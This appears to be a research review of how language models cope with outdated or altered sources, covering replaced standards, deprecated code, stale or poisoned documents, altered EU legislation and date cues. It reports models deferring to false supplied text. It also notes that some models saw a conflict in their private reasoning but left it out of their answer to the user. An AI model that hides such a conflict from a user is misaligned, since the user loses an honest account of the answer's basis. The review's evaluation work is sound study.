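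RFC 2616 said that a client with a single user should not keep more than two connections open to a server. The documents that replaced it in 2014 dropped that number, and RFC 9112 advises only that clients limit their connections. A model that still gives the limit as two is repeating advice that lapsed in 2014, although the old limit is the right answer for an engineer asking why a program from 2005 opens only two connections.

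The RFC index would make a good answer key for a test, since it is free and covers thousands of documents. Nobody seems to have published a test of language models based on it.

### A replaced standard that passed a reference check

Even a deliberate check of references can miss that a standard has been replaced. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) relates its advice on using Anthropic's coding agent to seventeen outside frameworks, including IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems and software. The handbook's first edition, from August 2026, cited the standard's 2016 edition, although IEEE had approved a new edition in November 2024 and published it in August 2025.

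A check of the handbook's references on 24 August 2026 confirmed that the DOI of the 2016 edition was correct. A DOI permanently identifies one document, so it stays correct after a newer edition comes out. The same check found other outdated references. For example, Soldani replaced version 1.0 of a framework for software supply chains with version 1.2, and cited the 2026 edition of a list of security risks instead of an older one.

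Missing the new edition of IEEE 1012 can't be counted as a language model's error, because Soldani does not say who or what looked up the reference. He writes that he did the verification himself, with no independent reviewer. He also discloses that two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, helped draft and review the book and build its automated checks.

In November 2026 Soldani checked every cited standard with its issuer again, this time to see whether the cited edition was current, and found the mistake. The handbook now cites the 2024 edition. He did not recheck what the standards require, so nobody has confirmed that the advice he linked to the 2016 edition fits the new one. He also added an automated test that rejects superseded editions of IEEE 1012, but it covers only that standard.

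### Building codes and other standards

The published tests on building codes measure whether a system can find and read the right clause. In the Canadian study of search methods described earlier, Aqib and colleagues ran 1,436 questions from the National Building Code, each with its answer and supporting passage, through six search methods. They scored the results with BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. They used one edition of the code, so a search could not return a superseded clause. BERTScore would probably have failed to detect one anyway, because old and new clauses are often very similar.

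*Table Comprehension in Building Codes using Vision Language Models and Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025), a related study by the same group, tested five small models that can read images. The models generally answered more accurately from a picture of the page than from the table converted to text. Fine-tuning on building-code tables more than doubled the accuracy of one three-billion-parameter model.

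This study also used one edition. At least one of its questions asks how long common nails must be to fasten boards up to 184 mm wide, with an expected answer of 51 mm, but neither the question nor the answer says when the rule applies. The table's heading limits that figure to places below certain levels of wind pressure and earthquake shaking. A model could get full marks without checking whether the rule applies to a particular house.

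A test of whether a model can recognize an outdated building code would need at least two editions of the code. It would also need the building's location and permit date, because provinces adopt editions at different times.

There is even less evidence on other standards. Nobody seems to have published a test in telecommunications, aviation or electrical engineering of whether models can separate requirements from recommendations, or normative from informative text. A test that only involved picking out sentences with "shall" would be easy. Including tables from informative annexes, which can look just like requirements, would make it harder and more useful.

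The cost of standards and the limits on copying them probably help explain the gap. The American Petroleum Institute's standard for pipeline valves, for example, is 184 pages long and refers to 100 other standards, according to Gjerver and colleagues. Researchers testing whether a model follows those references would have to buy many of the documents and could not publish the text with their results.

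### Deprecated calls

Much more evidence comes from software, where code and documentation are often free. Programmers use libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, by writing "calls" to particular functions. Before removing a function, a library's maintainers usually deprecate it, meaning it still works but they advise against using it. A deprecated function is roughly like a precedent that a higher court has criticised but not overruled.

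Functions, like RFCs, can form chains of replacements. The maintainers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, deprecated torch.gels in favour of torch.lstsq in August 2019, then deprecated torch.lstsq in favour of torch.linalg.lstsq in June 2021.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 pieces of real code that used a function from one of these pairs, cut each off just before the call, and had seven models write the next line. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, are now very old. Only 9% to 23% of their answers used either function in the pair, and 25% to 38% of those answers used the deprecated one.

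The models' choices depended heavily on the surrounding code. They used the deprecated function in 70% to 90% of these answers when the original programmer had used it, and in 9% to 18% when the programmer had used the replacement. The models seem to have matched the age of the code around them, which is often sensible. A project that still runs a 2019 release of PyTorch, for example, cannot use a function added in 2021. Wang and colleagues did not tell the models which version a project used, so their figures measure how often models choose deprecated functions but not how often that choice is wrong.

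The models had more trouble when a replacement looked much like the original. PyTorch's maintainers moved many functions to a new location without changing how they work, and about 50% to 70% of the relevant PyTorch answers used the deprecated function. The share was below 20% for NumPy, a library for numerical work.

Wang and colleagues also tried a repair that did not require the model to know whether a function was deprecated. When a model wrote a deprecated call, a program swapped in its replacement from a list and let the model finish the line. This fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls for each of the six open models.

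### Code for a stated version

Many software projects set the version of each library in a file, and programmers must write code for that version even if a newer one is better. The file works much like the federal rule that names old editions of the eye-protection standard. When neither a file nor a user specifies a version, a model may have to choose one. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) treats this choice as a separate problem that comes before compatibility.

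*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems about documented changes in 26 Python libraries. Each prompt named a version released between 2014 and 2023, and the researchers ran the model's code with that version installed. The best models at the time solved about half the problems, with OpenAI's o1 at 51%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 50% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 49%. Most of the models had probably seen these versions in training, so the difficulty was telling them apart. GPT-4.1 improved from 48.5% to 58.5% when it could search the documentation, and to 63.4% when it could see the error from a failed test and try again.

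A model that gives a wrong answer in this test might have failed with any version installed. Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* by running the same 316 tasks with older and newer versions of the libraries. The table gives the percentage of tasks that three open-weight models solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Older libraries, version not given | Older libraries, version given | Newer libraries, version not given | Newer libraries, version given |
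|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24.7 | 26.5 | 34.8 | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.7 | 28.6 | 36.8 | 36.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.5 | 35.3 | 41.4 | 44.3 |

A model that does not know the version has no reason to write different code for the two sets of libraries. The ten-point gap therefore suggests that these models write code for newer versions by default. Naming the version should have closed most of the gap if the models had known how the libraries had changed, but it closed only about one to three points. Giving the models source code from the installed libraries helped more, raising GPT-OSS-120B's score on the older libraries to 33.0%.

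*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, a library for scientific computing. It checked their answers against a record of which functions existed in each of 29 versions and what inputs each function took. The models answered from memory, without tools or extended reasoning. On a combined score, GPT-5.4 got 92.0 for functions that were the same in every version and 86.4 for functions that had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 89.3 and 82.4.

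This gap was widest for the newest versions, whereas Le-Anh and colleagues found that models did worse with older ones. Both results make sense if models do best with the versions that people have written most about, which would exclude very old releases as well as very new ones. Models may also do best with the medical guidelines that people have written most about.

Cipollone and colleagues also tested different prompts. Describing what the missing function should do raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but adding the version number did not raise it further. They conclude that current models are "version-oblivious", although this comparison cannot support so strong a claim. More than four in five of the functions in that task had never changed, so knowing the version could not help with them. The researchers also scored only the function's name, even though new versions more often change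 a function's inputs than its name.

The researchers' stronger evidence comes from asking models to list a function's inputs for a given version. Generally, 6% to 14% of the inputs the models listed belonged to another version. When the researchers repeated the PyTorch tests with extended reasoning on three models, scores rose, but the gap in scores between changed and unchanged functions widened just as fast from one release to the next.

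Models can also fail when the prompt tells them what has changed. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven mostly small models on 270 recent library changes. Each prompt described a change and asked for code that used it. With only a short description, 75% of the answers adopted the change at least in part, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation, 66% ran. When models did not adopt a change, they left the function out in 42% of cases and used the old one in 16%. Omission was also the more common failure when models updated medical guidelines.

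Newer models have overtaken all of these, and nobody seems to have published comparable results for the models released in autumn 2026.

### Why errors are easier to detect in software

Whether a function is available depends on the function and the installed version, both of which anyone can look up. It is harder to determine whether a precedent binds a judge, because that also depends on the court, the date, the question and the facts. Researchers can run the same code under two versions and get a clear result from each without asking experts to grade it. This is close to the test that Taranukhin and Shwartz proposed for law, in which the forum or date changes while the source stays the same. But the disagreements between commercial citators show that the correct answers to a legal test are themselves uncertain.

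Running the code does not catch every error. Deprecated functions still run, so researchers have to decide whether to accept them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use two policies in *Environment-Aware Code Generation*. The lenient policy, which suits someone who needs a program to work today, allows deprecated functions that still work. The strict policy, which suits someone who plans to upgrade the library, rejects them. In one of the problems by Misra and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini used a deprecated setting to draw a chart, and its answer failed a check that rejected that setting by name. Without such a check, the error might have gone unnoticed. Cipollone and colleagues similarly warn that models unaware of a change fall back on familiar functions that still run.

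Code can also fail for reasons unrelated to the version. Le-Anh and colleagues sorted 737 failures of code written without version information. Of these, 413 were failed assertions, which usually mean that the code ran but gave the wrong result. Only 97 occurred because Python could not find a name or attribute, the most obvious sign of a wrong version.

Software tests also leave out the conflict that makes legal authority difficult, between following a binding source and following one's own view of what is correct. A programmer writing for an old version doesn't face this conflict, because code for another version may not work. But a trial judge can write an opinion that ignores a binding precedent, and nothing stops her until someone appeals. A model could therefore become very good at matching versions without learning to follow a source it would otherwise judge to be wrong.

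Coding systems can at least use failed runs to correct themselves. In one comparison by Misra and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 42% of the problems when it could search the web, and 55% when it could also run its code before answering.

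## Experiments that supply an outdated document

Advice based on a replaced guideline or an overruled case doesn't trigger an error message the way code for the wrong software version can, so a model given an old document may have only its training to help it recognize the problem. Researchers study this by finding questions that a model answers correctly from memory, then giving it a document that contradicts the correct answer.

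### Memory against supplied text

The first experiments of this kind seemed to contradict each other. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues supplied fluent passages supporting a wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares these results and attributes the difference to the quality of the text, since a passage with one name swapped still contains details that fit the original name. This explanation is plausible, but the new experiments did not vary the quality of the text.

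How often a model follows a document depends on the wording of the request, so a figure reported without that wording means little. In a test of five models, a single false sentence was placed before each question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. GPT-5.5 followed it 98% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99%. On a smaller set of 100 questions, all five models gave the document's answer essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, but Llama 4 Maverick followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

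Invented errors are also a poor substitute for outdated documents, because outdated documents were once correct and many texts in a model's training data still support them. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of real facts that had changed, showed that outdated passages lowered models' accuracy even when current information was available.

### Correct answers that an old document overturns

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. The outdated advice was once correct, unlike the text in experiments that alter EU law. Each item has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer and a document supporting each answer. The documents are very short. In the most neutral version, the model sees a line beginning "Retrieved documentation from",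 then a year and the recommendation.

An outdated document can do harm only if the model would otherwise have been right, so the main measure leaves out every question that the model gets wrong unaided:

P = (1 / |E|) Σ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ*], summed over the questions i in E.

E is the set of questions the model answers correctly without a document, ŷᵢ is its answer to question i when given the outdated document, and yᵢ* is the current answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match, so P is the share of correct answers that the document overturns. An unclear answer counts as overturned even if it does not repeat the old advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 185 of 200 sampled answers.

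On the medical questions, the researchers varied the heading above the document and whether they told the model to follow it. The table gives P as a percentage for two small models from 2024.

| Heading | Told to follow the document | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | 37 | 30 |
| "Most current" | No | 61 | 34 |
| Neutral | Yes | 75 | 66 |
| "Most current" | Yes | 76 | 66 |

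The top row is the best evidence of a failure by the models. Nobody had told them to trust the document, yet about a third of their correct answers became wrong when they were given it. In the bottom two rows, the models were instructed to follow the documentation if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, so a model that gave the old answer did what the user asked, although a careful assistant would have added a warning. The heading "most current" was false. The prompt template also gave the document's year but not the current year, so a model had little basis for judging how old the document was.

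The comparison across fields used that instruction and the "most current" heading. The table shows how many correct answers the outdated document overturned.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39 of 51 (76%) | 34 of 55 (62%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 20 of 37 (54%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47 of 55 (85%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
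| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 of 56 (66%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 of 64 (91%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |

The larger models did worse than the smaller ones in medicine and better in software, so size gave no general protection against outdated documents. Knowing the answers did not reliably protect a model either. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every field without help, but in June 2026 an outdated document led it to change 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It changed a smaller share in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though the last two samples are very small.

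Ahmed and colleagues then supplied the current document for each of the 87 medical questions, again with the instruction to follow it. Four of the six models tested gave the current answer every time, and the other two missed one question each. The document corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that a model had got wrong from memory. A model that obeyed every document would also score almost perfectly on this test, so this result and the overturned answers together suggest that the models followed the document whether or not it was out of date.

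In another test, the models had to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain, given its date and the date of the question. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones, so the label was not a reliable warning. When a separate prompt told it to follow the outdated documents, it gave up 35 of its 53 correct answers despite its labels. Qwen2.5-7B was more cautious and labelled 76 of the outdated recommendations as uncertain, but it also gave up most of its correct answers when told to follow them.

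### One document at two dates

An outdated document differs from its replacement both in what it recommends and in whether it still applies. To separate these two differences, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 cases in which advice was reversed and official sources showed when the old advice had stopped applying. They gave a model the same old document twice, changing only the date of the question, and asked it to choose between the old and the current answer.

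For example, suppose a document from 2015 contains an instruction for courts to apply *Chevron*. That instruction is correct for a question set in 2020 but wrong for one set in December 2026, after *Chevron* was overruled.

The measure is the difference between two rates,

G = R(1) − R(0),

where R(1) is how often the model gives the old answer while the document is valid, and R(0) is how often it does so afterwards. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always follows the document scores 0, and so does one that always gives the current answer.

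The model's input always included the dates of the document and the question. In two of the three versions, the researchers also stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
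| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Given only dates, the two large models switched correctly from the old answer to the current one on 6 and 7 of the 50 reversals. When also given the end date, they switched on 47 to 50. This prompt didn't tell them to follow the document, so they can't have switched because they were obeying such an order. Once they had the end date, the large models passed a test close to the one Taranukhin and Shwartz proposed for law.

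Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply an explicit rule about validity but "do not reliably infer the same rule from ordinary date metadata". But that rule can't be inferred from dates alone. A document from 2015 may be obsolete by 2016 or still in force in 2026, depending on what happened in between. A model given only dates must rely on what it learned in training about any later reversal. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, six months before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. The low scores therefore reflect both reversals that a model had never learned about and reversals that it had learned about but did not apply, and the experiment doesn't show how many there were of each.

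The high scores also came from a test in which the model had the end date and only had to check whether the question's date came before or after it. Someone else had already done the legal or medical work of establishing the end date. This may be enough for a retrieval system that stores validity dates with each document. But a single end date can't express that the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in 2024 while leaving many results reached under it in place, or that a repealed statute still governs a dispute about earlier events. The experiment also left out the forum.

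### Swapping the date inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues next looked for the place where the date affects the answer inside the two large models. A language model processes text in layers. At every layer it has a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, and these numbers make up its internal state. The experiment used prompts that stated when the document stopped applying, and had four steps:

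1. Run the model on a prompt whose date falls while the document is valid, and save the internal state at the position of that date.
2. Run it on the same prompt with a later date, after the document has lapsed.
3. During the second run, replace the state at the date's position with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves back towards the old answer.

The researchers measured the preference in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The swap moved the preference by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. Even the smaller shift multiplies the odds of the old answer over the current one by about 2,500. The reverse swap moved the preference the other way by a similar amount. As a control, the researchers made the same kind of swap at the position of the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts. This moved the preference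 by only 0.04 and 0.03 logits.

These large numbers aren't very surprising, because the researchers made this swap at the first layer, where the state at the date's position contains little besides the date itself. Replacing that state is almost the same as typing a different date, which moved the preference by almost exactly as much (23.07 and 7.78 logits). The control confirms that the swap affected the right thing, but it doesn't show how the model uses the date.

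The researchers followed the effect to the last position in the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. In Llama, the effect first became clear there at layer 31 of 80, and three-quarters of it had arrived by layer 39. In Qwen, it appeared later, at layer 55 of 80, and four-fifths had arrived by layer 63. At the layers where the effect first appeared, nearly all of it came from attention, the component that moves information from one position in the text to another.

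Attention in each layer consists of many units called heads. Ahmed and colleagues picked the heads that mattered most on ten items and tested them on ten others, where eight of ten Qwen heads and seven of fifteen Llama heads still had a clear effect. They then tested the same heads on two unrelated tasks, comparing ordinary dates and deciding whether a number passed a threshold. One group of Llama heads carried 39% of the total effect in the document task, 36% in the date task and 35% in the number task, so these heads seem to do comparison in general. The Qwen heads were more specialised. Each of two groups carried about 8% of the effect in the document task and 4% to 6% in the date task, but about 1% or less in the number task. It makes sense that heads used for comparison took part in the document task, because the end date had already turned it into a comparison.

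This evidence covers a narrow case. It comes from only 20 items per model, which the researchers selected because the model already preferred the right answer at both dates. Each item offered two answers, and both models date from 2024. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier research in which heads that favoured memory and heads that favoured the supplied text switched roles when the conflict between memory and text changed slightly. So heads found on ten items could behave differently in a long answer about a real legal question.

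The researchers also could not restore overturned answers by altering a Qwen model's internal state. They calculated the direction in that state that separated current advice from superseded advice, and pushed the state along it while the model answered. At best, this restored 2 of 14 medical answers and 1 of 14 legal ones, no better than pushing in random directions.

### Ranking documents by date

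A system could instead try to keep old documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues built a search index with one current and two outdated documents for each question, and ordered the results by

score = 0.5 cos(d, q) + 0.5 r(d) + 0.1 s(d).

The first term is the cosine similarity between the document d and the question q. The second, r(d), is the document's year, scaled from 0 for the oldest in the index to 1 for the newest. s(d) is 1 if the text contains explicit language about replacing earlier advice.

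With correct dates, the share of overturned answers in law fell from 64% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 70% to 61% for GPT-4o. In medicine, it fell from 61% to 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62% to 53% for GPT-4o. More than half of the answers still went wrong in all four cases. Without dates, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. With wrong dates, the system never ranked the current document first.

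Even with every date correct, the formula would favour the newer Ninth Circuit decision over the binding Sixth Circuit one in the Cleveland case.

### Related tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 50 reversals on models from late 2026, but several studies from that autumn tested parts of it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) used the RFC index of internet standards as an answer key. They took 48 standards that later ones had replaced and wrote answers citing the old standards. They set each answer at two dates, one before the replacement and one after, and asked four models to check it. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other.

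GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 outdated citations and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43. Neither model objected to these citations when the question was set before the standard was replaced. Dates were usually enough for these models to recognize an outdated standard, probably because they could also see the newer one. The models had more trouble with standards that a later document had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported 8 of 48 such standards as replaced, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly reported 9.

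Shah and colleagues then added a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude caught all 48 outdated citations. The large models in the other study similarly succeeded once they had an end date. For 24 of the citations, the researchers also tried a record with the replacement removed, so it listed the old standard as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each model caught.

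| Model | Both texts, no record | With the faulty record | Faulty record, with a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The models usually did not flag the outdated citation. When warned, three of the four regained most of their earlier catches, but they also resumed raising false alarms about amended standards. Hellyer found many errors in commercial legal citators, so a model that relied on one could repeat its errors even when given evidence that a case had been overruled.

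Models can also respond to a date that has nothing to do with validity. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, each given with its last revision date and a supposed download date. For a question about a hockey player's team on 16 July 2025, one download date might be 16 July and the other 17 July. Swapping only the download dates between the versions lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open models. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%. Instructing the models not to choose by download date hardly helped. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both from 2026, showed only small effects on the Wikipedia pages.

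A date alone can be enough to get the newer fact from a model that already knows about the change. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, and Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models about the new map without supplying any documents. At least 20 knew of the reform, but 14 of those gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to undated questions about old addresses. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100%. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes a similar effect in four open models, where adding a date produced the newer fact in 61% to 81% of the cases in which the models had given an older one. These results support the suspicion that, when models were given only dates, some of their failures came from reversals they had never learned about.

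Phan and Nguyen also supplied passages from before and after the reform together. Small models without knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, compared with at most 5% for five models with that knowledge. The two groups also differed in size and developer, so knowledge may not fully explain the difference. Old values can cause errors even when memory plays no part. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a prompt changed the value of a variable several times, and 331 of the 333 errors were earlier values of that variable.

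A current document can also conflict with a model's outdated memory. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models with web search on facts that had changed after their training. The models gave the old answer 6.4% of the time when they read only the search results, and 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. Putting the page directly into the prompt cut one model's acceptance of outdated sports claims from 14 of 50 to none. The remaining failures suggest that a model can register the new fact and still not use it. In Qwen3-8B, a player's new club typically ranked above the old one at first, but the old club overtook it in the last few layers. Walters and colleagues did not intervene to test the cause of this pattern.

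A user could still catch many of these errors if the model mentioned the conflict. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, false documents on questions that all five could answer correctly. On multiple-choice questions, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict, and those that did were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models often noted the conflict in their private reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user. When the models had to use the documents in realistic writing tasks, they flagged nearly all of the most implausible ones but only about a quarter of the most plausible. A guideline that was official policy until last year would probably be among the most plausible documents a model could receive.

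## Experiments that alter, remove or relabel an official source

Some experiments use genuine guidelines or internet standards that have since been replaced. In others, researchers deliberately tamper with the sources. Some rewrote official texts to support a wrong answer, to test whether a model questions a text that looks official. Some removed the right authority, to test whether the model admits that none of its sources fits. Others left the text unchanged but put a different source's name on it, to test whether the name affects the model's answer.

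### Altered EU legislation

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on how European Union acts affect one another. Its benchmark, LEGAL-LINK-EU, has 1,127 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A language model wrote the questions from pairs of acts in EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, which records how the two acts are related. The questions cover seven relations equally: one act can repeal another, implicitly repeal it, make it obsolete, correct it, complete it, extend its validity or extend its application. An implicit repeal might consist only of a new threshold.

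One question is about which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had repealed the previous rules on saithe, but an older regulation still governed herring.

Models answered the questions under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, they saw only the question and the options. In the second, they also got the true texts of both acts. In the third, they instead got texts that another model had rewritten to point towards a wrong option without stating it. For the fishing question, that model put the word "UNIFORM" in the title, extended the new regulation to "all fishing voyages" completed after its publication, and moved the herring rules elsewhere, which made the new regulation seem to cover both fish. Every prompt with texts, true or altered, also included a warning that some details might be incomplete or misleading.

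Molfetta and colleagues ran the same three conditions on medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset, with background passages in place of legislation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for all seven models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Law: closed-book | Law: true texts | Law: altered texts | Medicine: closed-book | Medicine: true texts | Medicine: altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
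| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

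GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered 62.6% of the legal questions correctly from memory, 92.5% with the true texts and 13.4% with the altered ones. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the altered texts led the model to particular wrong answers rather than just confusing it. With those texts, it must have missed at least 79% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory. Altering only a fifth of the text was enough to cause much of the drop in accuracy, with GPT-OSS 20B scoring 35.7%.

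Molfetta and colleagues summarise the effect in a citation sycophancy index,

CSI = 1 − (T − A) / (1 − A),

where T is a model's accuracy with the true texts and A its accuracy with the altered ones. For GPT-OSS 120B,

CSI = 1 − (0.925 − 0.134) / (1 − 0.134) = 0.087.

The formula simplifies to (1 − T) / (1 − A), the error rate on the true texts divided by the error rate on the altered ones. For GPT-OSS 120B that is 7.5% divided by 86.6%. A low value is meant to show that a model gives way easily to a false text, but a model can also look more resistant because it makes more mistakes on the true texts. Llama-3.1 8B has the highest index, 0.47, partly because it got 32% of the questions wrong with the true texts. If its error rate on the true texts had matched GPT-OSS 120B's and its error rate on the altered ones had stayed the same, its index would have been 0.11.

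A second measure, the parametric override index, is meant to show how far a false text displaces what a model learned in training. It has the same weakness, because it equals the closed-book error rate divided by the error rate on the altered texts. A model that has learned less law gets a higher score, so its knowledge seems harder to displace.

### Whether larger models defer more

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to defer to a false text. They point out that GPT-OSS 120B scored lower on the altered legislation than the much smaller Qwen-3 8B, and that the sycophancy index falls as models get larger. But Qwen and GPT-OSS models come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

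Comparisons between models in the same family give the claim little support. On altered legislation, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B differed by 0.3 percentage points, or three or four questions. Qwen-3 8B did better than Qwen-3 4B, but its index is lower (0.17 against 0.25) because it also did better on the true texts. On altered medical passages, the larger model did better in both families. Ahmed and colleagues also found no consistent effect of size when they supplied outdated documents.

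Molfetta and colleagues also suggest that models trained to reason at length are more likely to rationalise whatever they are given. That may be true, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of this training from other differences between developers.

### Whether law is worse than medicine

They also conclude that models give way to altered passages most in law. The table supports this for some models and on some measures, but four of the seven models scored lower on altered medical passages than on altered legislation. The two GPT-OSS models show by far the clearest difference in the other direction, still answering more than half of the medical questions correctly.

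The result also depends on the baseline. Six of the seven models lost more in law than in medicine relative to their scores with true texts, but five of the seven lost more in medicine relative to their closed-book scores. The closed-book comparison better measures how much correct knowledge a false text displaces, and its result is the opposite of what Molfetta and colleagues concluded.

The legal and medical tests also differ in ways unrelated to their fields. The legal questions depended on the supplied acts, which raised scores by 21 to 36 points. The medical passages, which a language model had written as background, raised scores by at most 3 points. The medical prompt also gave a more explicit warning that the passages might be "partially incorrect", which could have helped the GPT-OSS models resist errors in them.

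### Whether following the altered text is a mistake

A low score on the altered legislation may not be a fault. If the altered fishing regulation were genuine, the "wrong" option would be the right answer, because the wording of a regulation in force determines what the law is. A model that reads carefully will do well on the unaltered texts and badly on the altered ones, as GPT-OSS 120B did.

A judge in a similar position, who remembers a regulation differently from the copy in front of her, doesn't decide the case from memory. If she is suspicious, she compares the copy with the official journal. The models had no second copy and could answer only with a letter, so they couldn't report a doubt. Their prompt did ask them to watch for misleading details, and some altered texts may have contained inconsistencies that a careful reader could catch. But the experiment can't show whether a model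 missed such clues or deferred to what looked like the official text.

Deferring to an altered medical passage is easier to call a mistake than deferring to altered legislation. Background text about a disease can simply be wrong, and a doctor who knows better should reject it. The GPT-OSS models mostly followed the altered legislation and often resisted the altered medical passages, which is roughly appropriate given this difference between the two fields. Their training or the wording of the prompts might explain this just as well as any understanding of the difference.

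Molfetta and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that language models "treat law as unstructured text rather than binding precedent". The sources were acts, not precedents, and a model that followed the wording of an act may have been treating it as binding. A fairer test would label each copy with its origin. For example, researchers could give the model a regulation from the official database and a conflicting version from an unknown website, then check whether it follows the official one.

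The results with the true texts are more encouraging. Given both acts, the better models could usually work out what the later one had done to the earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 98.8% on both express and implicit repeals. Only one of the seven models did worse on implicit repeals than on express ones. Molfetta and colleagues say that implicit repeals cause severe drops in performance, and cite Llama-3.1 8B's score of 62.1%, but Llama scored the same on express repeals. Three language models checked a sample of 100 questions, but the researchers report no check by lawyers, so some answers in the key may be wrong.

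### When the right authority is missing

A search may also return plausible authorities but not the right one. Molfetta and colleagues tested a related problem with ordinary legal exam questions, replacing the correct option with "None of the provided options is correct". GPT-OSS 120B's average score fell from 78% to 46%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 87% to 52%. Their scores on medical questions also fell, to 71% and 63% respectively.

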